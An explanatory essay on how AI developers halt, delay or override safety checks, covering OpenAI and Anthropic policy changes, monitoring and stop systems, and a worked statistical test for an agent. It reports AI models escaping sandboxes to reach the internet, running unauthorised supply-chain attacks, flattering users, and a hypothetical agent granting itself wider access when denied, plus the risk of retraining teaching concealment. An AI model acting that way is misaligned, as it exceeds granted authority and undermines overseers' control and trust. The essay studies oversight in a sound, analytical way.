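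OpenAI announced the cancellation just before DevDay, its conference for developers, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson doubts that the cancellation was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one making it, because the company loses money whenever it holds a model back and its competitors could gain from the delay.

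Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported the decision, comparing the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI acted on a large or small decline, and they can't use the case to predict what the company would do next time.

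OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while working on the failings, so the cancellation applied to one version, and OpenAI set no public condition for the next. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix the cause. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers can judge whether the repair worked by comparing that model's results on the same two evaluations with those of GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 Astra, and by checking whether the tests included situations that the engineers hadn't used in training.

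### OpenAI stopped training after a model reached the internet

The cancellation came during another halt. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported that the model was supposed to be training in an isolated environment but had connected to another company's chatbot.

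OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* says that both training and internal use resumed, so the halt also covered staff use.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms, announced in August, could have stopped the run that reached the internet. OpenAI went further than it had promised in that rule by stopping the training of all its most capable models.

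The wider halt turned out to be justified, because stopping only the run that escaped would have left OpenAI's other runs going with similar vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had closed many of the connections between its training environments and the internet, but kept some for recording measurements, storing logs and checking identities. It then set AI agents to attack the remaining services. Ifeng reported that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of them and used these to get limited internet access.

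OpenAI patched its software, tightened its network limits and reported the flaws to its suppliers. It then resumed training, but will keep internet access blocked until it believes its safeguards are sufficient. This is a good way to end a halt when the full repair will take a long time, because work can continue under a restriction that removes the immediate danger and has a stated condition for lifting it. The weakness is that OpenAI alone judges whether that condition is met.

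On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI published the guidelines that call for safety documentation on training runs. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so outsiders could not comment on the evidence before training resumed. An auditor should ask whether the resumed runs had the safety documentation and who had approved it.

### How OpenAI can stop a job within 35 seconds

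OpenAI described its central stopping system in November, in OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system tracks every research job that runs a model, whether for training, testing or processing data. Ifeng explains how it stops one:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model at work, and raises an alarm or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop the job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room, which marks it as stopped.
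3. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The software briefly stores recent permissions to avoid rechecking them, so an order can take up to 35 seconds to take full effect. OpenAI is trying to make orders take effect immediately. The software also refuses requests if someone tampers with Control Room. In November the system covered all frontier research jobs, and OpenAI was extending it to other jobs. The company's public products use a separate shutdown system.

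The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated monitor triggers the stop. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A dangerous job could therefore run for about an hour before the 35 seconds began. Automatic pauses shorten this delay. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's system now stops a job by itself if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. This rule includes both a trigger and a default action, and it works without anyone having to respond.

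If staff can stop one job in seconds and restart it after checking, they have less reason to wait for proof before stopping it, though they still have to decide when to stop it.

### Anthropic delayed a training run without a failed check

When OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Smaller-scale research would continue.

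Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. The firm commitments to delay in Anthropic's policy cover only models past its research-automation threshold, so readers would need to check the latest Risk Report for such a model before concluding that the policy required the delay.

Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The training delay has an earliest end date, which is easy to check but would arrive even if the security work had gone badly. The release pause depends on the filters improving, which is a more relevant condition, but outsiders can't check it unless they know which test the filters must pass. A stronger rule would combine a minimum period with a published test.

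The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the 42-day training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. The estimate is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and the company's competitors don't have to stop.

The estimate is a good reason not to expect one company's pause to slow the whole field much, but it does not measure whether the delay achieved what Anthropic said it was for. If six weeks of security work prevents someone from stealing the next model, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postpones no dangerous capability. To judge whether it was worthwhile, outsiders would need to know which security and alignment problems Anthropic meant to fix and whether it had fixed them by January.

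### Whether written rules or company choices produced the halts

| Case | Finding | What the company did | Condition for resuming or release | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Need for ASL-3 not ruled out | Released it with ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards in place | Yes |
| Astra, August 2026 | Critical hacking ability not ruled out | Paused work that missed new controls; released it after 27 days | New controls for each activity; sufficient safeguards for release | Partly |
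| Training pause, summer 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | Stopped some training for two weeks, and the largest run until 28 August | Better isolation and monitoring; more evidence of alignment | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse than its predecessor on two alignment tests | Cancelled the release | None published | No |
| Training pause, September 2026 | Model reached the internet | Stopped its most advanced training for 11 days | Training without internet access | Only for the activity involved |
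| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks; paused general releases | January at the earliest; better misuse filters | Voluntary, according to Amodei |

The companies' own leaders had the final say in all six cases.

The cases somewhat support the view that voluntary rules can bind a company. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because its policy put the burden of proof on the developer, and OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Astra even before release. Both companies had written their rules long before they knew which models would be affected. OpenAI also accepted delays, which suggests that its framework had some influence.

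The other view is that the companies were choosing case by case, and it fits more of the table. OpenAI's two training pauses and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond what its published rules required, as did Anthropic's training delay, by Amodei's account. The companies also set most of the exit conditions after the halts had begun. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop", but that statement doesn't specify what evidence would change the company's mind.

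In September, OpenAI chose a broader halt than its August procedure required, and that was the better decision. The same discretion, however, allowed it to release Astra when monitoring had become less reliable, and to keep selling it after the British institute's bad results. The release and the continued sales may both have been defensible, but OpenAI had published no limit that anyone could check them against.

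The rules worked best for dangerous capabilities, where the developer had defined a threshold and linked it to specific safeguards. They had much less effect on alignment failures, where the policies rarely set a fixed consequence for failing a test. This suggests that the wording of a policy affects what companies do. If OpenAI had published a limit for deception before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, the cancellation would have been much better evidence that voluntary rules can bind companies.

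These cases probably also make the companies look more careful than they are. A halt tends to become public, because a company has to explain a late model or wants credit for its caution. When a company sees a bad internal result and continues, outsiders may never hear of it. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. If these evaluators are allowed to publish their findings, they could count the failed checks that led to no action as well as those that led to a halt.

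## Recognising a check that has been overridden or redefined

A company can avoid the consequence of a failed check by overriding or redefining the check. Overriding means going ahead despite the failure, without changing the rule. Redefining means changing the test, the limit or the rule so that the result no longer counts as a failure or no longer has the same consequence.

An outsider with the records can spot an override, because the company's actions don't match its written rule. A redefinition is harder to catch, because the company has followed the rule as it now reads. Companies also have good reasons to change their rules, since tests go out of date and some thresholds turn out to be based on the wrong measure. NASA's handling of a space shuttle fault shows how a series of such changes, each made for a reason, can remove a safety limit altogether.

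### NASA gradually accepted a fault that destroyed Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the designers had not intended hot gas to damage them.

Engineers first found a damaged O-ring in November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. NASA kept flying, partly because it expected the second ring in the joint to hold if the first failed. In December 1982 it concluded that it couldn't always count on the second ring, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, but a few months later it waived that requirement for the joint.

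As more rings came back damaged, engineers estimated how deep the erosion could go and tested whether a ring cut to that depth would still seal. Damage up to that depth then counted as acceptable. In 1985, after a flight on which one ring had failed to seal and its backup had eroded too, the NASA manager in charge of the boosters imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

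The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, criticised the reasoning behind these decisions. Managers had noted that the erosion on one flight reached only a third of the depth at which the ring would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under normal traffic. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

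On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather because cold made the O-rings less flexible. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the engineers' objection. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the group had been expected to prove the launch unsafe. The FAA likewise expected proof of danger when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the second crash.

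The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures. Each safe return with damaged rings made the damage look more normal, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. If so, an auditor who checked only whether NASA had followed its procedures would have found little wrong. The auditor would also have needed to examine how the definition of acceptable damage had changed since 1981.

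### Five questions to ask about a change

An outsider can ask the following about any change to a safety rule:

1. When did the company make it? A change made before the test is less suspicious than one made after the result, or just before the rule would have applied.
2. Did it make the rule stricter or looser?
3. Did the company disclose it, with the old text and its reasons?
4. Who approved it, and would that person have suffered from a delay?
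5. Would the old text have been triggered? To find out, apply the old rule to the new result and see what the company would have had to do.

The fifth question matters most. If the old rule would not have required any action, the company gained nothing from the change this time. If the old rule would have required a halt and the company loosened it after seeing the result, the company should have to show that the change wasn't an evasion, for example by showing that it would have made the same change if the model had passed. This is easier to show when the company fixed a fault in the scoring software, because the fault would need fixing whatever the score. It is harder when the company decided that a limit was too strict, because few companies would decide that after meeting the limit comfortably.

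A company that openly abandons a safeguard hasn't deceived anyone, but disclosing the change doesn't make its customers any safer.

NASA does badly on all five questions. Under the original design, any erosion would have counted as a failure, but NASA loosened that standard after finding damage. The manager responsible for the boosters approved the waivers, and news of the problem didn't reach the officials who needed it. The AI cases are more mixed.

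### OpenAI released a GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, and within days the company restored the previous one. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI explained the decision in early May. Its standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, and later described that as the wrong decision.

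The user trial was a poor reason to dismiss the testers' doubts. People who enjoy flattery tend to prefer a flattering model, so the users' approval was partly a result of the flattery. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in training, and thought this might have weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

No rule required OpenAI to stop when testers felt uneasy, so this was not quite an override. Afterwards, the company promised to let such warnings block a release even when the numbers looked good, and to consider blocking releases over behaviour problems such as deception. This was an honest revision because, although it came after a failure, OpenAI made it publicly and made the rules stricter. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra sixteen months later fits the promise, but the promise set no limit that could have required it.

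### A watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI at least twice of breaking California's SB 53 by not following its own safety policy. The first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this classification required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

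Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. OpenAI called the wording of its Preparedness Framework "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. According to the clarification, the extra safeguards are necessary only if a model has both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous.

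The clarification has several marks of a redefinition. It narrowed the rule, and OpenAI published it only when releasing a model that would have triggered the rule under the broader reading. OpenAI did disclose the change, but it wrote the framework and could have clarified it at any time in the previous ten months. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release.

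OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently in two parts of the same decision. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity but was treating it as High anyway. Although OpenAI also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, it accepted indirect evidence that the model fell short. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous tasks. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards.

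The second complaint, in September, was about assessments that seemed to be missing. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it would place the model in one of three tiers, which would determine the safeguards. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers.

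OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It again cited the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and it did assess all these models under that framework. That answers much of the complaint about hacking and weapons, but not the complaint about loss of control. As the Midas Project pointed out, the framework doesn't assess loss of control as a separate category.

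OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. That could still be a problem, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, the omission is more serious, because the tiers trigger the safeguards and the company would not know which ones its own rule requires.

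At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, OpenAI could owe up to $3 million if a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, or up to $12 million (3 × 4) if it counted each missing tier separately. Either sum is small for OpenAI, so losing would probably hurt its reputation more than its finances.

### California has sued OpenAI, mainly over the Hugging Face attack

In February the California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It acted publicly only after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. By the end of September the office had opened a formal investigation into that incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

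*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The introduction focuses on the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents and does not mention the missing risk tiers. The suit therefore shouldn't be read as official support for the Midas Project's complaints, which no court has decided.

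Some of the state's allegations describe overrides. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

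If OpenAI's staff saw the signs and ignored them, they overrode a failed check, but if everyone missed the signs, the check didn't work. The second explanation fits OpenAI's own account that monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped. The state says OpenAI has given state investigators little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages, so the evidence needed to settle this may come out only in court.

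### The UK's findings on Astra had no set consequence

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) came out on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released the model. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that Astra attacked software projects outside its assignment in 29.2% of the simulated tests, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

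The institute had run the tests before the release. OpenAI's system card of 3 September contained a section on the institute's alignment evaluations, so OpenAI knew at least some of the results when it launched the model. The shorter safety overview OpenAI published the same day didn't mention them and described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

OpenAI based that description on its own tests, in which Astra never tried to cheat by attacking surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol often did. These results may be compatible with the institute's. When the institute told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks in the scenarios most likely to provoke them fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. So Astra may be good at obeying explicit limits but bad at inferring unstated ones. Customers would want to know both, since people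 rarely list everything an assistant shouldn't touch.

OpenAI had some grounds for going ahead. The institute had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks in the product, and acknowledged that Astra might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. But OpenAI hadn't said beforehand how it would weigh an outside result that conflicted with its own. Without such a rule, a company can emphasise whichever test went better, as Biogen could with its two aducanumab trials.

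OpenAI kept Astra on sale after the institute's report, but at about the same time it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of a similar failing. The two decisions could be consistent, because withdrawing a model that customers already use is more disruptive than cancelling one they have never had. But they show how much the outcome depended on who ran the test and when the result became public. OpenAI had also announced its own alignment evaluation that could block a model's internal use, but it had announced no equivalent for results from outside evaluators.

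### Anthropic narrowed a security standard days before applying it

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic revised its ASL-3 security standard, which specifies which thieves its defences must be able to stop. The previous version included the company's own employees. The new one excluded "sophisticated insiders", a group that included staff who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process model weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time.

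Anthropic listed the change in its record of policy updates but didn't announce it separately. Under its policy, the board approved such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has never shown whether its defences would have met the old standard. If they fell short, the old text would have required the company to improve them or hold the model back.

There is a reasonable case for the new wording. Engineers need access to the weights to do their jobs, and stopping a skilled, trusted employee from stealing them is much harder than stopping an outside criminal. But Anthropic could have made that case in 2024, when it last rewrote the standard in full. By waiting until a week before the standard applied, it made a defensible change look like an evasion, and it published too little for outsiders to rule out evasion.

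Anthropic had its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 ready on time, but it had just reduced what they were required to do. This weakens Claude Opus 4 as an example of a rule that worked.

### Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made much larger changes in February 2026. It dropped its commitment to pause and moved the toughest security requirements, which were meant to stop theft by governments, into its recommendations for the whole industry.

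The threshold for AI research changed too. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy had two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. At the lower level, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the model's risks to an acceptable level.

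Version 3.0 kept only one threshold, a doubling of the 2018–2024 pace of progress, which Anthropic had previously used to measure the higher level. A model that could replace a junior researcher but not double the pace of progress would have triggered the old rule and not the new one. The new Risk Reports might contain some of the same analysis, but Anthropic no longer had to show that the risks were acceptable.

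Anthropic made these changes before any unambiguous failure. It wrote in its announcement that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels (Anthropic, 2026). It also admitted that some models had clearly approached the existing thresholds, and that it couldn't be sure whether they had crossed them. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. A long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

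That uncertainty makes the fifth question hard to answer. A model could trigger the old rules without anyone proving that it was dangerous, as happened with Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic was finding it harder to prove that a model was not dangerous.

Anthropic was open about most of the changes and published its reasons, but hacking was an exception. The old policy had listed it as an ability under active assessment, though not as a formal category. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed the reference without explanation. Anthropic should have explained why, given how many software vulnerabilities its Mythos model went on to find.

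The policy became stricter in some ways, including new promises to report on riskier internal models and to try to match competitors' better safeguards. These additions suggest that Anthropic wasn't simply trying to escape its obligations, but they don't replace a promise to stop.

### OpenAI made room for weaker safeguards before it needed them

OpenAI added its exception for competitors with weaker safeguards in April 2025, in a general rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. It first treated one of its models as High three months later, so it wrote the exception before knowing which model might benefit.

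Judged by the five questions, this was an honest revision. It loosened the framework, but OpenAI published it early and attached conditions. If OpenAI uses the exception, that decision will need its own scrutiny, because the company will then know which release it is trying to save. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge using the exception, so outsiders should at least know when to look.

The same rewrite removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks. A similar category, harmful manipulation, appeared in the Frontier Governance Framework a year later. It was one of the categories for which the Midas Project could find no tier. A reader who compared only the two newest documents would miss that OpenAI once tracked persuasion under its main policy.

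OpenAI's next rewrite will be harder to judge. It announced the revision in August 2026 after finding that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and most of the framework dated from December 2023, as Constantin reported. The new version could well be stricter, since the Hugging Face attack exposed gaps. Readers can check by keeping a copy of the 2025 text and applying both versions to Astra.

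The table leaves out who approved each decision, because the company made its own decision every time.

| Case | When | Effect on the rule | Disclosure | Would the old text have been triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | After testers' warning | None at first; stricter after the withdrawal | Full account after the withdrawal | No rule covered the warning |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | On release | Narrower reading | In the system card | Disputed |
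| Missing risk tiers | Three releases after May 2026 | None, but the assessments appear to be missing | No tiers published | Yes, if OpenAI didn't assign them |
| UK findings on Astra | Tests before release, report after it | None | In the system card, but not in the safety overview | No specific rule covered the result |
| ASL-3 security | Eight days before it applied | Looser | In the record of updates | Unknown |
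| Anthropic's version 3.0 | As models neared the thresholds | Mostly looser | Open, with reasons for most changes | Unclear |
| OpenAI's competitor exception | Three months before its first High model | Looser | Published in the framework | No |

### Why Anthropic moved away from fixed rules

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic alone stopped, the others would take the lead, and it would be less able to do safety research on the most advanced models or to influence how the world handles them. In its view, the pause would have made everyone less safe.

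This argument holds only if competitors are close enough to take the lead during the pause and are less careful than the company that stopped.

Whether they could take the lead depends largely on how long the pause lasts. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks meeting the old policy's highest security standards could have meant stopping for years. RAND has said the most demanding level on its scale isn't currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. A company that stopped until it reached that level might never catch up. This is an argument against promising to meet an impossible standard before continuing, but a much weaker one against pausing for a few weeks, as in the pauses OpenAI took in 2026.

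The second condition is harder to check because each company is judging itself. A company that drops its safeguards to keep up with a careless rival also becomes more like that rival. If three companies each believe they are the careful one, all three can use the argument to justify continuing.

Anthropic also argues that severe consequences discourage staff from admitting that a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be more candid because their conclusions don't trigger a severe penalty. This is plausible, especially when the evidence is as ambiguous as Anthropic's results on biology, because staff could then conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold without lying.

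AI developers are under pressure to understate risk both because a failed check has consequences for them and because they judge the result themselves. A developer could keep the consequence but have an outside body judge whether the model has triggered it, much as a monitoring committee judges the results of a drug trial. Anthropic has argued that suitable organisations don't yet exist for regular outside review, which is a reason to help create them. Removing the consequence makes it easier for a developer to report honestly, but an honest report of high risk may then change nothing.

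Anthropic's experience gives some support to both sides. It says the old policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because the ASL-3 standard required them. Karnofsky says this requirement worked because it was ambitious but achievable, while the higher levels were neither well defined nor achievable in time. If he is right, firm rules should require things that a company can do. Version 3.0 instead relies heavily on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public but not binding.

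### Whether the old promise was ever binding

Critics reply that a promise is only useful when the company would rather break it. Anthropic didn't need a policy to stop it from releasing a dangerous model when it had little to lose by stopping. If it could drop the promise as its models approached the thresholds, the promise never constrained it.

The critics go a little too far. The old policy affected how Anthropic spent its time and money for more than two years, as the work on filters shows. It also influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted similar frameworks within months. But the critics are right about the pause itself. If a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, the policy is only a prediction of its behaviour, and outsiders should have treated it as one.

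In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

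The broader exception covered much the same situation that Anthropic later gave as its reason for dropping the promise. The footnote made the commitment conditional, but many people hadn't read it. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it. The disclosure question therefore applies to the original promise as well as the revision, because people are likely to remember a headline promise without the exception in its footnote.

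Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, disliked version 3.0 at first and then warmed to it. They considered three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and done so when necessary, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

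Williams and Freund still had serious concerns. They thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report calling the risk too high while defending the release wouldn't get the same attention. They worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. The Future of Life Institute found that other leading developers did weaken or void their pledges to pause. This doesn't prove that they were copying Anthropic, since all of these companies face the same competition.

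Their three options don't include replacing the open-ended pause with a limited one that Anthropic would actually carry out. For example, Anthropic could have promised a six-week delay for any model that crossed a threshold, while outsiders reviewed the evidence. Williams and Freund suggested similar but smaller commitments, such as requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain level of ability.

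Nine months after version 3.0, Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks without waiting for its competitors. This suggests that it could manage a short pause, and that it gave up more in February than its own argument required. It doesn't prove that Anthropic would have kept a promise to pause at a bad time, because a company can choose a convenient time for a voluntary delay.

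## Writing a consequence rule and auditing one

Many of the disputes over OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies were about points the companies could have settled before testing, such as what counted as a failure and who could decide to go ahead anyway. A hypothetical case shows how a developer might settle them.

The developer has built an agent that manages staff accounts for other companies. It creates accounts, resets passwords and changes who can open which files. Each customer specifies what the agent may change, and any other change is an unauthorised action. Before release, the developer must show with 95% confidence that the agent takes unauthorised actions in fewer than 1% of tasks.

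### How many runs the test needs

Each test run is one complete task in a simulated company, and the agent fails the run if it takes an unauthorised action. If the agent's true failure rate is 1%, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is 0.99ⁿ. The developer wants this chance to be no more than 5%, so that an agent at the 1% limit rarely passes by luck. The chance is 5.004% after 298 runs and 4.95% after 299, so the agent must complete 299 runs without a failure to pass.

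*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives the same figure, and 2,995 clean runs for a limit of 0.1%. The limit should depend on the harm. At 10,000 tasks a day, a 1% failure rate means 100 failures a day. A customer might accept that if each failure is a wrong permission that takes a minute to undo, but not if the agent permanently deletes accounts.

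The developer could also allow one failure. The chance of at most one failure is 0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which first drops below 5% at 473 runs.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

All three tests are about equally strict with an agent at the limit, but the longer ones are less likely to fail a good agent by bad luck. The developer has to choose one in advance. If it plans for 299 clean runs but extends the test to 473 runs if it sees one failure, an agent at the limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

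These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble real work. If the 299 runs are really 30 tasks with slightly different wording, the evidence may be closer to what 30 runs would provide. Thirty runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

### The agent fails four of 300 runs

The developer plans for no failures and tests the agent on 300 tasks. The agent fails four, or 1.3%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 0.36% to 3.38%.

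The interval includes 1%, so the result doesn't prove that the agent is over the limit. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would fail at least four of 300 runs about 35% of the time. A manager who wanted to release the agent could truthfully say that the result is consistent with meeting the limit, though it is also consistent with a rate of 3%. The check failed because the developer had to show that the rate was below 1% and couldn't.

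Because the plan allowed no failures, the check failed as soon as the agent took its first unauthorised action, and the halt should start then. The developer can still finish the remaining runs in the simulation, since any further failures will help its engineers find the cause.

### Halting the agent and telling people

The engineer on duty stops the release. Staff have also been trying the agent on the developer's own accounts, so the engineer removes its ability to change those accounts. Staff can still use it to look things up, because a separate server blocks every change.

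Under R-BED, this kind of restriction is acceptable for a serious unresolved risk only if a control outside the model prevents the harm from reaching people and tests have shown that the control works. Releasing the agent to 5% of customers wouldn't be enough, because it would reduce the number of people harmed without preventing the harm.

The developer also has to decide which other versions to restrict. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) says that if a batch fails a laboratory test and the failure is real, the drug maker must extend its investigation to other batches that may have the same problem. The agent's developer therefore gives the four failed tasks to an older version already on sale, which fails one of them.

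Customers rely on the older version, so the developer keeps it available but requires a reviewer at the customer's company to approve each change. This works only if reviewers read what they approve. Srivastava suggests planting errors among the requests and measuring how many reviewers catch.

The safety lead informs the board and an outside reviewer by the next working day, and warns customers who use the older version. Makers of approved drugs have three working days to report a distributed batch that fails its specifications, unless they find the result invalid within that time. In its example framework, METR gives developers two to 15 days to report serious incidents, depending on the harm. A failed test of an unreleased model would not usually be an incident, so the consequence rule needs its own deadline.

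### Finding the cause

The engineers first check whether a problem with the test caused the failure. The FDA lets a drug maker invalidate a result only if it has documented an event during the test that can reasonably be said to have caused that result.

Suppose the engineers find that the simulation gave the agent the wrong list of permissions in one of the four failed runs. Without that run, the agent has still failed three of 299. Even if all four were invalid, the developer would have only 296 clean runs, three short of the number it needs. The engineers should also look for the same fault in the clean runs, because it could make an unauthorised action look authorised.

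The other three failures share a cause. When the agent got an "access denied" message, it gave itself wider access and finished the task. The engineers can confirm this by deliberately triggering the message in new tasks, which is much faster than waiting for it to appear in ordinary ones. Triggering the message also lets them test the repair directly.

The FDA requires an investigation even when a company has already rejected the batch. An AI developer should likewise find the cause even if it abandons the agent, because it may train the next one the same way.

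### How a repair can hide a failure

The engineers could retrain the agent, or they could add a server that checks each change against the customer's permissions. Srivastava treats every repair as a new claim that needs its own evidence. This matters most for retraining, because the agent may learn to conceal the behaviour the engineers wanted to remove.

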